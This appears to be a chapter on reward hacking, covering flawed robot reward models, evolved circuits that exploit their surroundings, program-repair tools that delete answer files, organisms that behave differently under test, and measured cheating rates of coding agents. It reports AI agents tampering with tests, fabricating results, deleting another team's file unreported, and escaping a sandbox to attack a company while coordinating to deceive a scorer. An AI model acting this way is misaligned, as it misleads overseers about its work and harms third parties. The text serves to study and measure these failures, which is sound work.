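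A simulated arm faces a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The arm is told to open the middle drawer, and it succeeds if that drawer ends up at least 54 millimetres open. If it fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimetres further, the trial counts as a wrong-drawer failure.

After the policy had learned from demonstrations, the researchers trained it further in simulation for 5,040 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer received eight frames of video and the instruction, and returned a probability of success, which served as the reward. For comparison, they repeated the training with a reward based on how far the middle drawer had actually opened, which the simulator records exactly. They also ran the resulting policies on a real arm. The table gives percentages of trials.

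| Policy | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on true completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

In simulation, training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Both rose in each of five separate training runs. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The two methods differed only in the reward, so the extra wrong-drawer failures came from Robometer's scores. Training on a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, showed the same pattern, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

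An engineer who watched only the success rate would have seen it climb from 17% to 27% and concluded that the training was working.

### What survived on the real arm

For the hardware test, the team built a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet in front of a Franka Research 3, a common laboratory robot arm. They ran the original policy, three policies trained on Robometer and three trained on true completion, with 120 trials for each of the three conditions. No policy received further training on the robot.

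The original policy pulled the wrong drawer in 10 of its 120 trials, the Robometer policies in 29 and the completion policies in 12. The gap between the Robometer and completion policies is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The researchers had chosen this comparison before the first trial. Each Robometer policy pulled the wrong drawer more often than any completion policy.

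The policy learned to pull the upper drawer in simulation because a flawed reward model rewarded it, and this behaviour carried over to real motors, friction and camera images. Koos's walking robot lost about two thirds of its distance on hardware, but the Robometer policies pulled the wrong drawer almost as often on the real arm as in simulation. Their success rate fell more, from 27.4% to 17.5%, though part of that drop may reflect a slightly stricter test, since the real drawer had to open 6 centimetres.

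The researchers classified each trial by how far the drawers had moved, so these figures show what the robot really did. To test whether Robometer would also reward the wrong drawer in the real world, Luo and colleagues gave it the videos of the original policy's real trials. It gave wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.59, successes 0.34 and other failures 0.01. Those averages include only 10 wrong-drawer failures and 13 successes, so the exact values are uncertain, but the flaw clearly persisted with real images. Anyone using Robometer to monitor the real arm would have seen good scores for the wrong drawer.

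A person looking at the same frames could easily tell the drawers apart, so the failure was in the scoring, whereas the hovering hand was a failure of sensing. The researchers located the problem by scoring the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every score fell almost to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to videos in which the middle drawer had opened, 0.75 on average against 0.60. Robometer evidently responds to the kind of task but hardly to which drawer the instruction names.

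### How good accuracy hid the flaw

Engineers normally test a reward model before training against it. A standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On the original policy's simulated trials, Robometer reached 0.850, which looks respectable.

That figure mixes two very different kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 mostly made little progress on anything. Robometer separated successes from the unproductive failures with an AUROC of 0.914, but from the wrong-drawer failures with only 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

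(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

The unproductive failures are so common that the wrong-drawer failures hardly affect the average. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, its overall AUROC would have been about 0.76.

### Predicting which failures will grow

Training makes a robot choose the wrong drawer more often if doing so earns more reward than what the robot was doing before, even if choosing the right drawer would earn just as much or more.

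The reason follows from how such training works. It raises the reward but penalises the policy for moving too far from its original behaviour. If p₀ is the original probability of some course of action, r its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best compromise gives that course of action a new probability proportional to

p₀ × e^(r/β)

The table applies this formula with β = 0.5 and gives every trial the average score for its outcome. It is a simplified illustration, not the team's own calculation. The score for other failures follows from the published averages.

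| Outcome | Share before | Average score | e^(r/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more frequent by replacing low-scoring failures. According to Luo and colleagues, gentle training makes an outcome more frequent if its average score exceeds the average of the outcomes it can replace. Here the average over all trials was 0.32, so an average score of 0.61 was enough. Luo and colleagues calculated the increases from the score of every trial, setting β to match the rise in reward that training had achieved. This gave 9.7 points for success and 7.2 for the wrong drawer, while the measured increases across eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2.

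The harder a policy is optimized, the more it matters which outcome gets the very highest scores. In a restricted experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each of which produced a different way of moving. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 trials and successes fell from 12 to 4. An engineer who was tracking success would at least have noticed the drop.

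The team made the drawer predictions for Robometer itself after the training, so it tested the rule on another task, this time making the predictions before training. The simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube of nearly the same red stood nearby. The original policy mostly chose a cube by its position rather than its colour. A wrong stack therefore replaced a right one, so the relevant comparison was between the scores for wrong and right stacks.

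Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only if the decoy was in that position. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when the decoy was there, and cut them from 18% to zero when the two cubes were swapped. In a third arrangement, the decoy was sometimes blue, which Robometer distinguished from red much better, so the researchers predicted no increase. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero. This is strong evidence for the rule, because the same reward model had opposite effects on the same task, as predicted.

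Engineers can also use the rule as a check. They run the original policy, sort its failures, score all the outcomes with the reward model, and see which failures score higher than the outcomes they can replace. This took 120 to 512 trials, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The predictions held in all nine of the team's studies, including seven where the team made them before training.

However, someone has to sort the failures and must know to count opening the wrong drawer as a category. The check also can't detect a trick that the original policy never performs. It might have missed Krcah's somersaulting poles for both reasons.

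### Putting the other objects back

The team's repair removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program redraws the stored frames with every object that the instruction doesn't name in its original place, and Robometer scores the new video. If the arm pulled the upper drawer, the new video shows that drawer where it started and the arm accomplishing nothing. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

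Policies trained on these scores did about as well as those trained on true completion. In simulation, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9. On the real arm, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the repair eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

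A simpler rule failed. When the team withheld the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, successes fell from 88 to 25 of 512 trials. Almost every successful attempt also nudged another drawer slightly, so the rule withheld the reward from attempts that had succeeded.

Redrawing the pictures requires a simulator that can move objects back afterwards, so it can't be used for training on a physical robot. It also works only if the instruction names everything that should move. An instruction to make room on the table names none of the objects the robot has to move, so the redrawn video would hide all the robot's work. The repair also leaves Robometer no better at telling drawers apart. The team suggests training reward models on examples of the right action applied to the wrong object.

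### General-purpose models as judges

Schroeder and colleagues tested whether large general models recognise failure more reliably than a specialised model like Robometer, using 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real arm. Each policy began with random movements, and its only reward was a model's running estimate of its progress. Policies reached a success rate of at least 50% on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, on 5 with Gemini, and on 24 with SOLE-R1, a much smaller model that the team had trained for this purpose.

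With GPT-5 or Gemini as the judge, policies that failed usually had high perceived success (the highest progress the judge reported) but low true success. With SOLE-R1 as the judge, failed policies usually had low values for both, so an engineer could see from the reported progress that they had failed.

The researchers also manually reviewed 100 recorded attempts. False perception of success was the main error in 42% of the failures under GPT-5, 38% under Gemini-3-Pro and 9% under SOLE-R1. These percentages are rough because there were so few recordings per model. The general models mistook a hidden object for a lifted one and a nearby gripper for a grasp, much as people did with the simulated hand in 2017.

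SOLE-R1's training data included many failures. The team inserted random movements into simulated demonstrations and played parts of real videos backwards, so that the data showed progress being lost as well as gained. A version trained almost entirely on good demonstrations was much easier to exploit. But the full version is so cautious that it often misses brief events such as a latch opening, and a robot that receives no credit for opening the latch may never learn to open the door.

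The real-arm part of this study covers only six tasks, with one training run for each. It offers less evidence about physical robots than the drawer trials do.

The same judge can also score the same recording differently when the instruction is reworded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had models score recordings of real robots against instructions that were worded differently but meant the same thing. One model gave a recording 1 out of 5 when the instruction was to pick up a radish and then place it in a bowl, and 5 out of 5 when it was to place the radish in the bowl after picking it up. When the rewording replaced an action with a description of the result, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave both passing and failing scores to 61% of the recordings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16% and RoboReward-8B to 11%.

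RoboReward-8B was among the steadiest models in that test, yet it rewarded the robot for the wrong drawer in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. Both results may have the same cause, since a model that ignored the instruction would give the same score for every wording and every drawer.

### Sensor faults built into a simulator

Errors in a robot's own sensors can also make its reward inaccurate. An inertial measurement unit, which robots use to estimate their movement, has a maximum reading and can't accurately measure motion that exceeds it. An optical-flow sensor, which estimates speed from how the ground moves across its image, can also fail. A policy rewarded for measured speed might learn to cause these errors.

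In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) gave simulated robots false bonuses that imitate two sensor faults. A four-legged robot receives a bonus when it hits the ground hard while moving forward, as if its inertial sensor were overloaded. A two-legged robot receives a bonus when it moves fast with its front end low, as if its optical-flow sensor were failing. Random movements rarely trigger either bonus, but robots trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to exploit both.

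The defence tests each surprising reward before the agent learns from it. The program makes two copies of the agent, trains one with the new experience and one without it, and scores both by the standards the agent has learned so far. If the copy trained with the new experience scores worse, the program discards that experience. Agents with this defence did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

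The defence requires early experience that is free of the exploit, so that the agent's first standards are sound. Random movements provided that experience here because they rarely triggered the faults. They might not have worked for the simulated hand, which would sometimes move between the camera and the object by chance.

Opryshko and colleagues added the bonuses directly to the reward and did not simulate the sensors' electronics. Their experiments show that a learning agent will exploit such a fault if it exists, but not that a particular real sensor has it. For the exploit to work on hardware, the behaviour must also be physically possible. A real arm can easily pull a drawer that is already ajar, which helps explain why that habit survived the move to hardware. The four-legged body has to strike the ground hard at speed, and simulators calculate ground contact poorly. A real robot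 using the same gait might never hit the ground hard enough to overload its sensor, in which case the exploit would fail even if the sensor had the fault the simulation assumed. To find out, someone would have to run the gait on hardware and compare the robot's own speed estimate with an independent measurement, such as the motion capture used to track Koos's walker.

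## An evolved oscillator that turned out to be a radio

An optimizer can also work directly on hardware, where there is no simulated physics to exploit. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which artificial evolution connected real transistors to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. Some of the high-scoring circuits evolved into radio receivers that amplified signals from computers in the laboratory instead of generating their own.

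### Ten transistors and no capacitors

Layzell had built a board with sockets for components and about 1,500 electronic switches, whose settings determine how the components are connected. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) reports that a computer can reset all the switches in under a millisecond. The evolutionary algorithm bred switch settings and scored each one by measuring the real circuit it produced. For this experiment the board held ten transistors, which can amplify a signal.

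Most oscillators get their timing from a capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it through a resistor. Slow oscillations need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell left capacitors out to see whether an oscillator could evolve without them. The target frequency was 25 kilohertz (kHz), or one cycle every 40 microseconds.

Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation gave evolution nothing to select. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. The full score was

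score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength (amplitude) of the output and f is its average frequency, both over 20 readings. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target. The ratio of the lowest reading to the highest rewards steadiness, since it reaches 1 only if all 20 readings are equal. The constant k converts frequency to volts, with 25 kHz giving 3 volts.

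Below 60 hertz (Hz), only amplitude counted toward the score. This stopped circuits from earning points for frequency by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, so Layzell had foreseen one way a circuit could use an outside signal. But the readings were 100 microseconds apart, so all 20 covered only 2 milliseconds.

### A borrowed signal

Ten of the 20 evolutionary runs produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1% of the target and amplitudes of at least 100 millivolts. Other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and that its frequency fluctuated rapidly.

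Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, which happened to be stable enough for 2 milliseconds. The board's copper tracks served as an aerial. They led to an open switch with such a high resistance that even a very faint signal did not drain away. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came close and fell if that person was earthed.

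The hand test shows that the circuits were sensitive to their electrical surroundings, but it doesn't prove that the signals came from the PCs. Bird and Layzell state that the signals did, but they describe no trial with the PCs switched off, which would have tested this directly.

The table shows the formula applied to invented outputs, each with an average frequency of 25 kHz. The calculations assume that amplitude is in volts and that the radio's frequency varies between 15 and 35 kHz over a longer time.

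| Output | Amplitude | f_min / f_max | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real oscillator | 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.10 |
| Radio, over 2 milliseconds | 0.03 | 1.00 | 3.03 |
| The same radio, over a longer time | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.32 |

Over 2 milliseconds, the radio scores only about 2% less than the real oscillator.

This was a measurement exploit, because Layzell wanted a circuit that generates a steady signal, and these circuits neither generated their signal nor kept it steady. The readings missed the unsteadiness because they stopped before the frequency had time to change. But the exploit also depended on a real physical effect that nobody had planned for. Copper tracks pick up radio waves, which gave the circuits a signal to amplify.

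Bird and Layzell were pleased with the result because they were interested in how new senses evolve. They count the radio as only the second device to construct its own sensor, after an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. They argue that a simulation could not have produced it, because a programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can reach a simulated circuit. Layzell's circuits could exploit anything in the room, whereas Sims's swimmers were limited to what was in the program, including its errors.

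### Shielding the board or sampling for longer

A metal enclosure around the board would have blocked the PCs' radio signals, and the radio circuits would have lost most of their score. Shielding only the room might not have worked, because the computer that ran the evolution was itself a PC connected directly to the board. Neither kind of shielding would have changed the measure, so a circuit that generated its own erratic signal could still have scored well if the signal held steady for 2 milliseconds.

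Sampling for longer would have exposed these circuits regardless of where their signals came from, because the fluctuation was obvious on an oscilloscope. This makes it the better fix, but it is slow. Each test took up to 8 milliseconds: 1 to set the switches, 5 to let the circuit settle and 2 to take the readings. Extending the readings to 100 milliseconds would have made each test about 13 times as long.

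Even a long recording can show whether a signal is steady but not where it comes from. If a power supply in the room had given off a constant 25 kHz signal, a circuit that picked it up would have passed. To detect this, someone would have to switch off the equipment or move the board and see whether the signal continued.

The choice of what to measure matters as much as how long to measure it. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern chip and scored it by counting its pulses for a full second, 500 times as long as Layzell's readings. The best circuit was still erratic, and its measured frequency missed the target by as much as 100 Hz. They suggest, among other explanations, that one second may be too short. The scoring method may also be a cause, because a total doesn't show how evenly the pulses are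 spaced, and a circuit whose total varies can hit the target once by luck. Layzell's steadiness ratio, applied over the whole second, would have penalised uneven pulses.

Dharna and colleagues group cases by how they would be fixed, and they count the radio as an exploit of the environment rather than of a faulty reward. But the two fixes here would put it in different groups, because shielding changes the environment and longer sampling changes the reward.

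### Real oscillators that depended on the room

Some circuits did oscillate as intended but still relied on their surroundings. Bird and Layzell report that some worked only until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had good power supplies and filters, but the circuits apparently responded to tiny disturbances in the supply voltage. They worked again after being reloaded, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that this order left some electric charge that the circuits needed to start.

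In earlier experiments, circuits had relied on the oscilloscope used to observe them. Its probe gave current a path to ground, and when Layzell unplugged it, the circuit stopped working. A simulation that modeled the oscilloscope as a resistor reproduced the working circuit, which confirmed the explanation.

The successful oscillators also depended on their particular components. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Layzell also simulated the circuits, including all the stray capacitance he expected in the hardware, but the simulated versions did not oscillate. This reverses the usual reality gap, in which a design works in the simulator and fails on hardware.

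### A chip that told two tones apart

The best-known example of this dependence is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex and described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997). He evolved it in a 10 by 10 corner of cells on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose many small logic cells can be reconnected by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

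This would be easy with a clock or a capacitor to time the waves, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, and one cycle of even the faster tone lasts 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson's measure was much more demanding than Layzell's. Each circuit received ten half-second tones, five of each kind, and its score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two kinds. The order was random every time. A fixed order can let a circuit score well without distinguishing the tones. Lehman and colleagues describe neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but instead alternated their answers because the experimenters had alternated the objects.

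Thompson also had to correct a flaw in the scoring. The instrument that averaged the voltage gave slightly different readings for the two tones, even when a circuit just copied its input to its output. Evolution would get stuck on these useless circuits, so Thompson adjusted the formula until they scored zero.

After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones perfectly. Thompson then looked for cells it didn't need by holding their outputs constant, and found that only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. Even after much further analysis, nobody could say which property of the silicon let the circuit time the waves.

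### How far the chip's solution travelled

The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range of temperatures it was exposed to during evolution, centred on about 31 °C. Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At both temperatures, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions, which makes it sound more fragile than it was.

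When Thompson loaded the design into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the evolved population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original design also did worse on another chip of the same model.

Evolved circuits can be harder to transfer between modern chips. When Whitley and colleagues copied their evolved oscillator to three other chips of the same model, two produced no output and the third ran at a completely different frequency. The chips were similar enough that a simple oscillator the team had designed by hand ran on four of them at frequencies within 6% of each other. The evolved circuit evidently relied on small differences between chips that had little effect on the hand-designed one.

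Thompson's circuit really did tell the tones apart, so it was not a measurement exploit. It resembles a dynamics exploit, because the chip's designers meant the cells to work as digital logic and evolution used them as analogue amplifiers. But Thompson had hoped for this and deliberately left evolution free to do it, so Lehman and colleagues list the circuit among legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, not among exploited bugs.

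### Effects that are real but local

Real physics has no calculation errors, but it has many effects that designers don't plan for. A solution that relies on one of these effects works only where that effect is present. A falling tower relies on gravity and would fall in any laboratory on Earth, whereas Thompson's circuit relied on the delays of particular cells, which differ even between two corners of one chip.

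The formula for splitting an inflated score applies here if P′ is the laboratory where the circuit evolved and P is the place where someone will use it. If the radio stays in Layzell's laboratory, the two are the same, and the measurement term accounts for the whole overstatement. In a field with no computers nearby, the circuit would lose its signal and most of its score, and the dynamics term would account for that loss. The radio is therefore a measurement exploit that might stop working if moved, even though no simulator was involved. It might still work in another office full of PCs if they gave off similar signals.

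For Thompson's circuit, the measurement term is close to zero everywhere. The dynamics term is zero in the original corner of the chip and about 7% of the score in the other corner. A careful measure could not have prevented that loss, because the measurements were correct but all came from one place.

As a remedy, Thompson proposed evolving each circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on how well it worked on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so evolution would take no longer. Whitley and colleagues report that Thompson later created such a set-up, called the Evolvatron. Bird and colleagues caution that constraining evolution makes circuits more robust but gives up some of the advantages of unconventional designs.

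The proposal resembles domain randomization, but a simulator can vary only the properties that its programmers included, whereas ten real chips also differ in ways that nobody has listed. However, if all ten were tested near the same PCs, a circuit that relied on the PCs' radio signals could still pass on every chip.

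## Programs that passed their tests by interfering with them

Layzell's radio circuits scored well without doing the intended task, but they could not change the measurement itself. A computer program may be able to, because it often runs on the same machine as its test and can alter or delete files the test relies on. Some early examples come from automated program repair, in which one program tries to fix faults in another.

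### How GenProg evolves a repair

GenProg repairs programs using artificial evolution. *ARJA* (2017), which presents a later system of the same kind, explains that GenProg starts with a faulty program and a set of tests. At least one test fails because of the fault, while the tests that pass show what the program should keep doing. GenProg makes many copies of the program and changes each at random by deleting a statement, replacing it with another or inserting another before it. A copy's fitness is the number of tests it passes, and fitter copies tend to leave more offspring.

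Tests check only some of what a program should do. Suppose a shop's program crashes whenever a customer asks for a refund. Deleting the lines that handle refunds stops the crash, and the new version passes every test if none of them checks that customers get their money back. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) calls this overfitting and notes that it affects every repair method that uses tests to judge whether a program is correct.

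*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) compares two earlier evaluations of GenProg. One counted a bug as repaired if the patched program passed its tests, and reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. The other also required the patch to be correct and acceptable to a developer, and accepted only 2 of 105. The tests therefore overstated GenProg's success by about 50 percentage points, although judging correctness is partly subjective and another reviewer might have accepted a few more patches. The whole gap belongs to the measurement term, since no simulation was involved.

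GenProg does sometimes find real repairs. The Java study ran its own version of GenProg on 224 other bugs and judged that it repaired 5 correctly, including 4 that no other system in the comparison repaired.

### An empty list, missing files and a long sleep

Lehman and colleagues describe three overfitted patches that surprised the researchers. In the first, MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have caught the error.

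In another experiment, programs scored higher the more closely their output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the files, and the test gave perfect scores when the files were missing. A test could easily do this by accident. For example, a test that counts the lines of the answer file that a program got wrong will count no mistakes if it treats a missing file as empty.

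A single random edit, which led one program to make the deletion, ruined the test for the whole population. The other programs got perfect scores too, so deleting files gave the program no advantage over them in selection.

The third trick got around a limit on processor time, which the researchers had set to stop programs from running out of control. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, using no processor time and so never reaching the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

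The empty list and the long sleep exploited scoring rules that left something out, although the test observed both programs correctly. The deleted files are closer to a reporting failure, because the test reported a perfect score when it could no longer compare anything. One could also argue that the answer files are part of the scoring rule, but on either view, this was the only one of the three programs that damaged the test.

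According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during the test

Charles Ofria, who studies digital evolution, had a test that worked correctly but gave misleading results. His digital organisms were small programs that copied themselves and competed for space in a computer. An organism that performed certain tasks ran its code faster and so copied itself faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and needed to stop them from also evolving to copy themselves faster.

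Lehman and colleagues report that whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. It removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise.

The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, while inputs in the main environment varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs. They passed as harmless and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

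Ofria next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but organisms then evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Testing each mutant three times would reduce that chance to 12.5%, but the survivors would still multiply faster than the other organisms. An organism that performed the tasks a tenth of the time would pass all three tests 73% of the time.

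The test failed at the sensing stage. It measured copying speed accurately, but the organisms behaved differently during the test than they did elsewhere. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

Leike and colleagues distinguish reward gaming, in which an agent finds behaviour that the reward function wrongly scores highly, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that produces the score. Returning an empty list and sleeping for a long time were gaming, and deleting the answer files was tampering. Ofria's organisms also gamed their test, because they changed their own behaviour without interfering with the test.

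Tampering is possible only if the agent's actions can reach the measuring process. The boat in CoastRunners could steer but couldn't rewrite the score counter, so it could only game the score. GenProg's programs could delete the answer files because the computer they ran on let them. If the researchers had kept the files on another machine, the programs couldn't have deleted them, but the empty list would still have passed the sorting test. A stricter sorting test would have caught the empty list but wouldn't have protected the files.

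Designers can be wrong about what an agent can reach. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI ran agents on a cybersecurity test inside an offline sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

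*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts these cases differently, putting test rewriting, reward tampering and tricks with camera angles into one class called environment-level exploitation. This makes sense if the environment includes everything outside the agent. But the label could suggest that the tricks would disappear in a different environment, as box surfing would on a real floor. A program that rewrites its tests exploits how people measure its success, and they may well measure it the same way after training.

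### The tests are the real instruments

GenProg's tests were real software tests, unlike the simulated water in which Sims's swimmers evolved. Software companies run tests like these, on real files and with real limits on processor time, to decide whether to accept a repair, so the dynamics term is zero. A program that returns an empty list will pass a company's sorting test for the same reason that it passed GenProg's.

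The program keeps its score but still doesn't sort. The company will find out when a customer receives an empty list, or perhaps later if people rarely read the list.

How well a trick carries over still depends on how similar the tests in training are to those in the real world. If an agent learns during training to exploit a bug in one test program, the trick will be useless at a company that uses a different program. Writing code that handles only the cases in the visible tests will work at any company that shows the agent its tests and checks nothing else. Deleting files falls between the two, because it works only where the agent has the necessary permissions.

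### How often coding agents cheat

GenProg made random edits, but today's coding agents are language models that can read the tests, write code and run commands. When these agents pass tests by interfering with them, researchers usually call it reward hacking or cheating.

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 during an evaluation and similar behaviour by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a preliminary evaluation (cited in Thaman, 2026, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found that cheating was widespread on hard tasks, occurring in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

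Thaman built a set of tasks to measure such behaviour in 13 models released in 2024 and 2025. The agents had to process data, investigate computer logs or speed up programs, usually in several steps. Each task had an honest solution and also offered shortcuts. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the agent's reach recomputed the answers, and a separate program searched the record of each run for signs of cheating, so an agent could get the right answer and still count as having cheated.

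Some agents took answers from information that was not part of the task. Others skipped required steps and made up the results, tailored their work to the visible checks, or changed part of the evaluation. To test the cheating detector, Thaman reviewed 50 runs that it had flagged and 50 that it had not. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained cheating.

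Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which cheated only 0.6% of the time. The two models have the same architecture and the same initial training on text, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages cheating, although the later training also differed in other ways and the counts are small. If the rates cover every task, including those Thaman linked into chains, each model attempted 180 tasks, and R1-Zero cheated on about 25 and V3 on about 1.

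When Thaman made the tasks harder to exploit, for example by removing access to files meant for the grader, the average rate of cheating fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%. The agents still solved as many tasks as before. In one case, o3 had copied its answers from a grader's file, but it solved the same task honestly once it could no longer see the file. However, some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

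In 72% of the cheating episodes, the agents explicitly justified the shortcut in their written reasoning, often as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

Newer models differ even more from each other. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each one five times.

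| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Each model had only 125 runs, five for each of 25 scenarios, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% amounts to about one run. Faisal's 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is also wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of models with similar scores therefore means little, but chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

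Gray Swan also counts behavior other than interference with tests. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This did free up space, so the agent achieved the literal goal, but it harmed the other team. An agent that falsified the measurement of free space would be more like GenProg's file-deleting program.

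### The objection that researchers plant the flaws

Thaman and Gray Swan chose scenarios in which an agent could cheat, so we may learn little from their rates about ordinary work, where the tests may be sound and the agent has no access to the answers. Dharna and colleagues mostly leave highly staged demonstrations out of their collection of surprising AI behaviour, and prefer cases that came up while researchers were studying something else.

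*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that people and language models are both unreliable at spotting cheating in records of an agent's work. But if researchers plant a known flaw in a realistic task, a program can automatically detect whether an agent has used it.

The objection is right that such a rate applies only when there is an opportunity to cheat. If an agent cheats in 30% of tasks that have an exploitable flaw, and one in twenty ordinary tasks has a flaw it can find, it will cheat in 1.5% of ordinary tasks. Calculating that last figure requires knowing how common such flaws are in ordinary tasks, which a benchmark with planted flaws can't measure.

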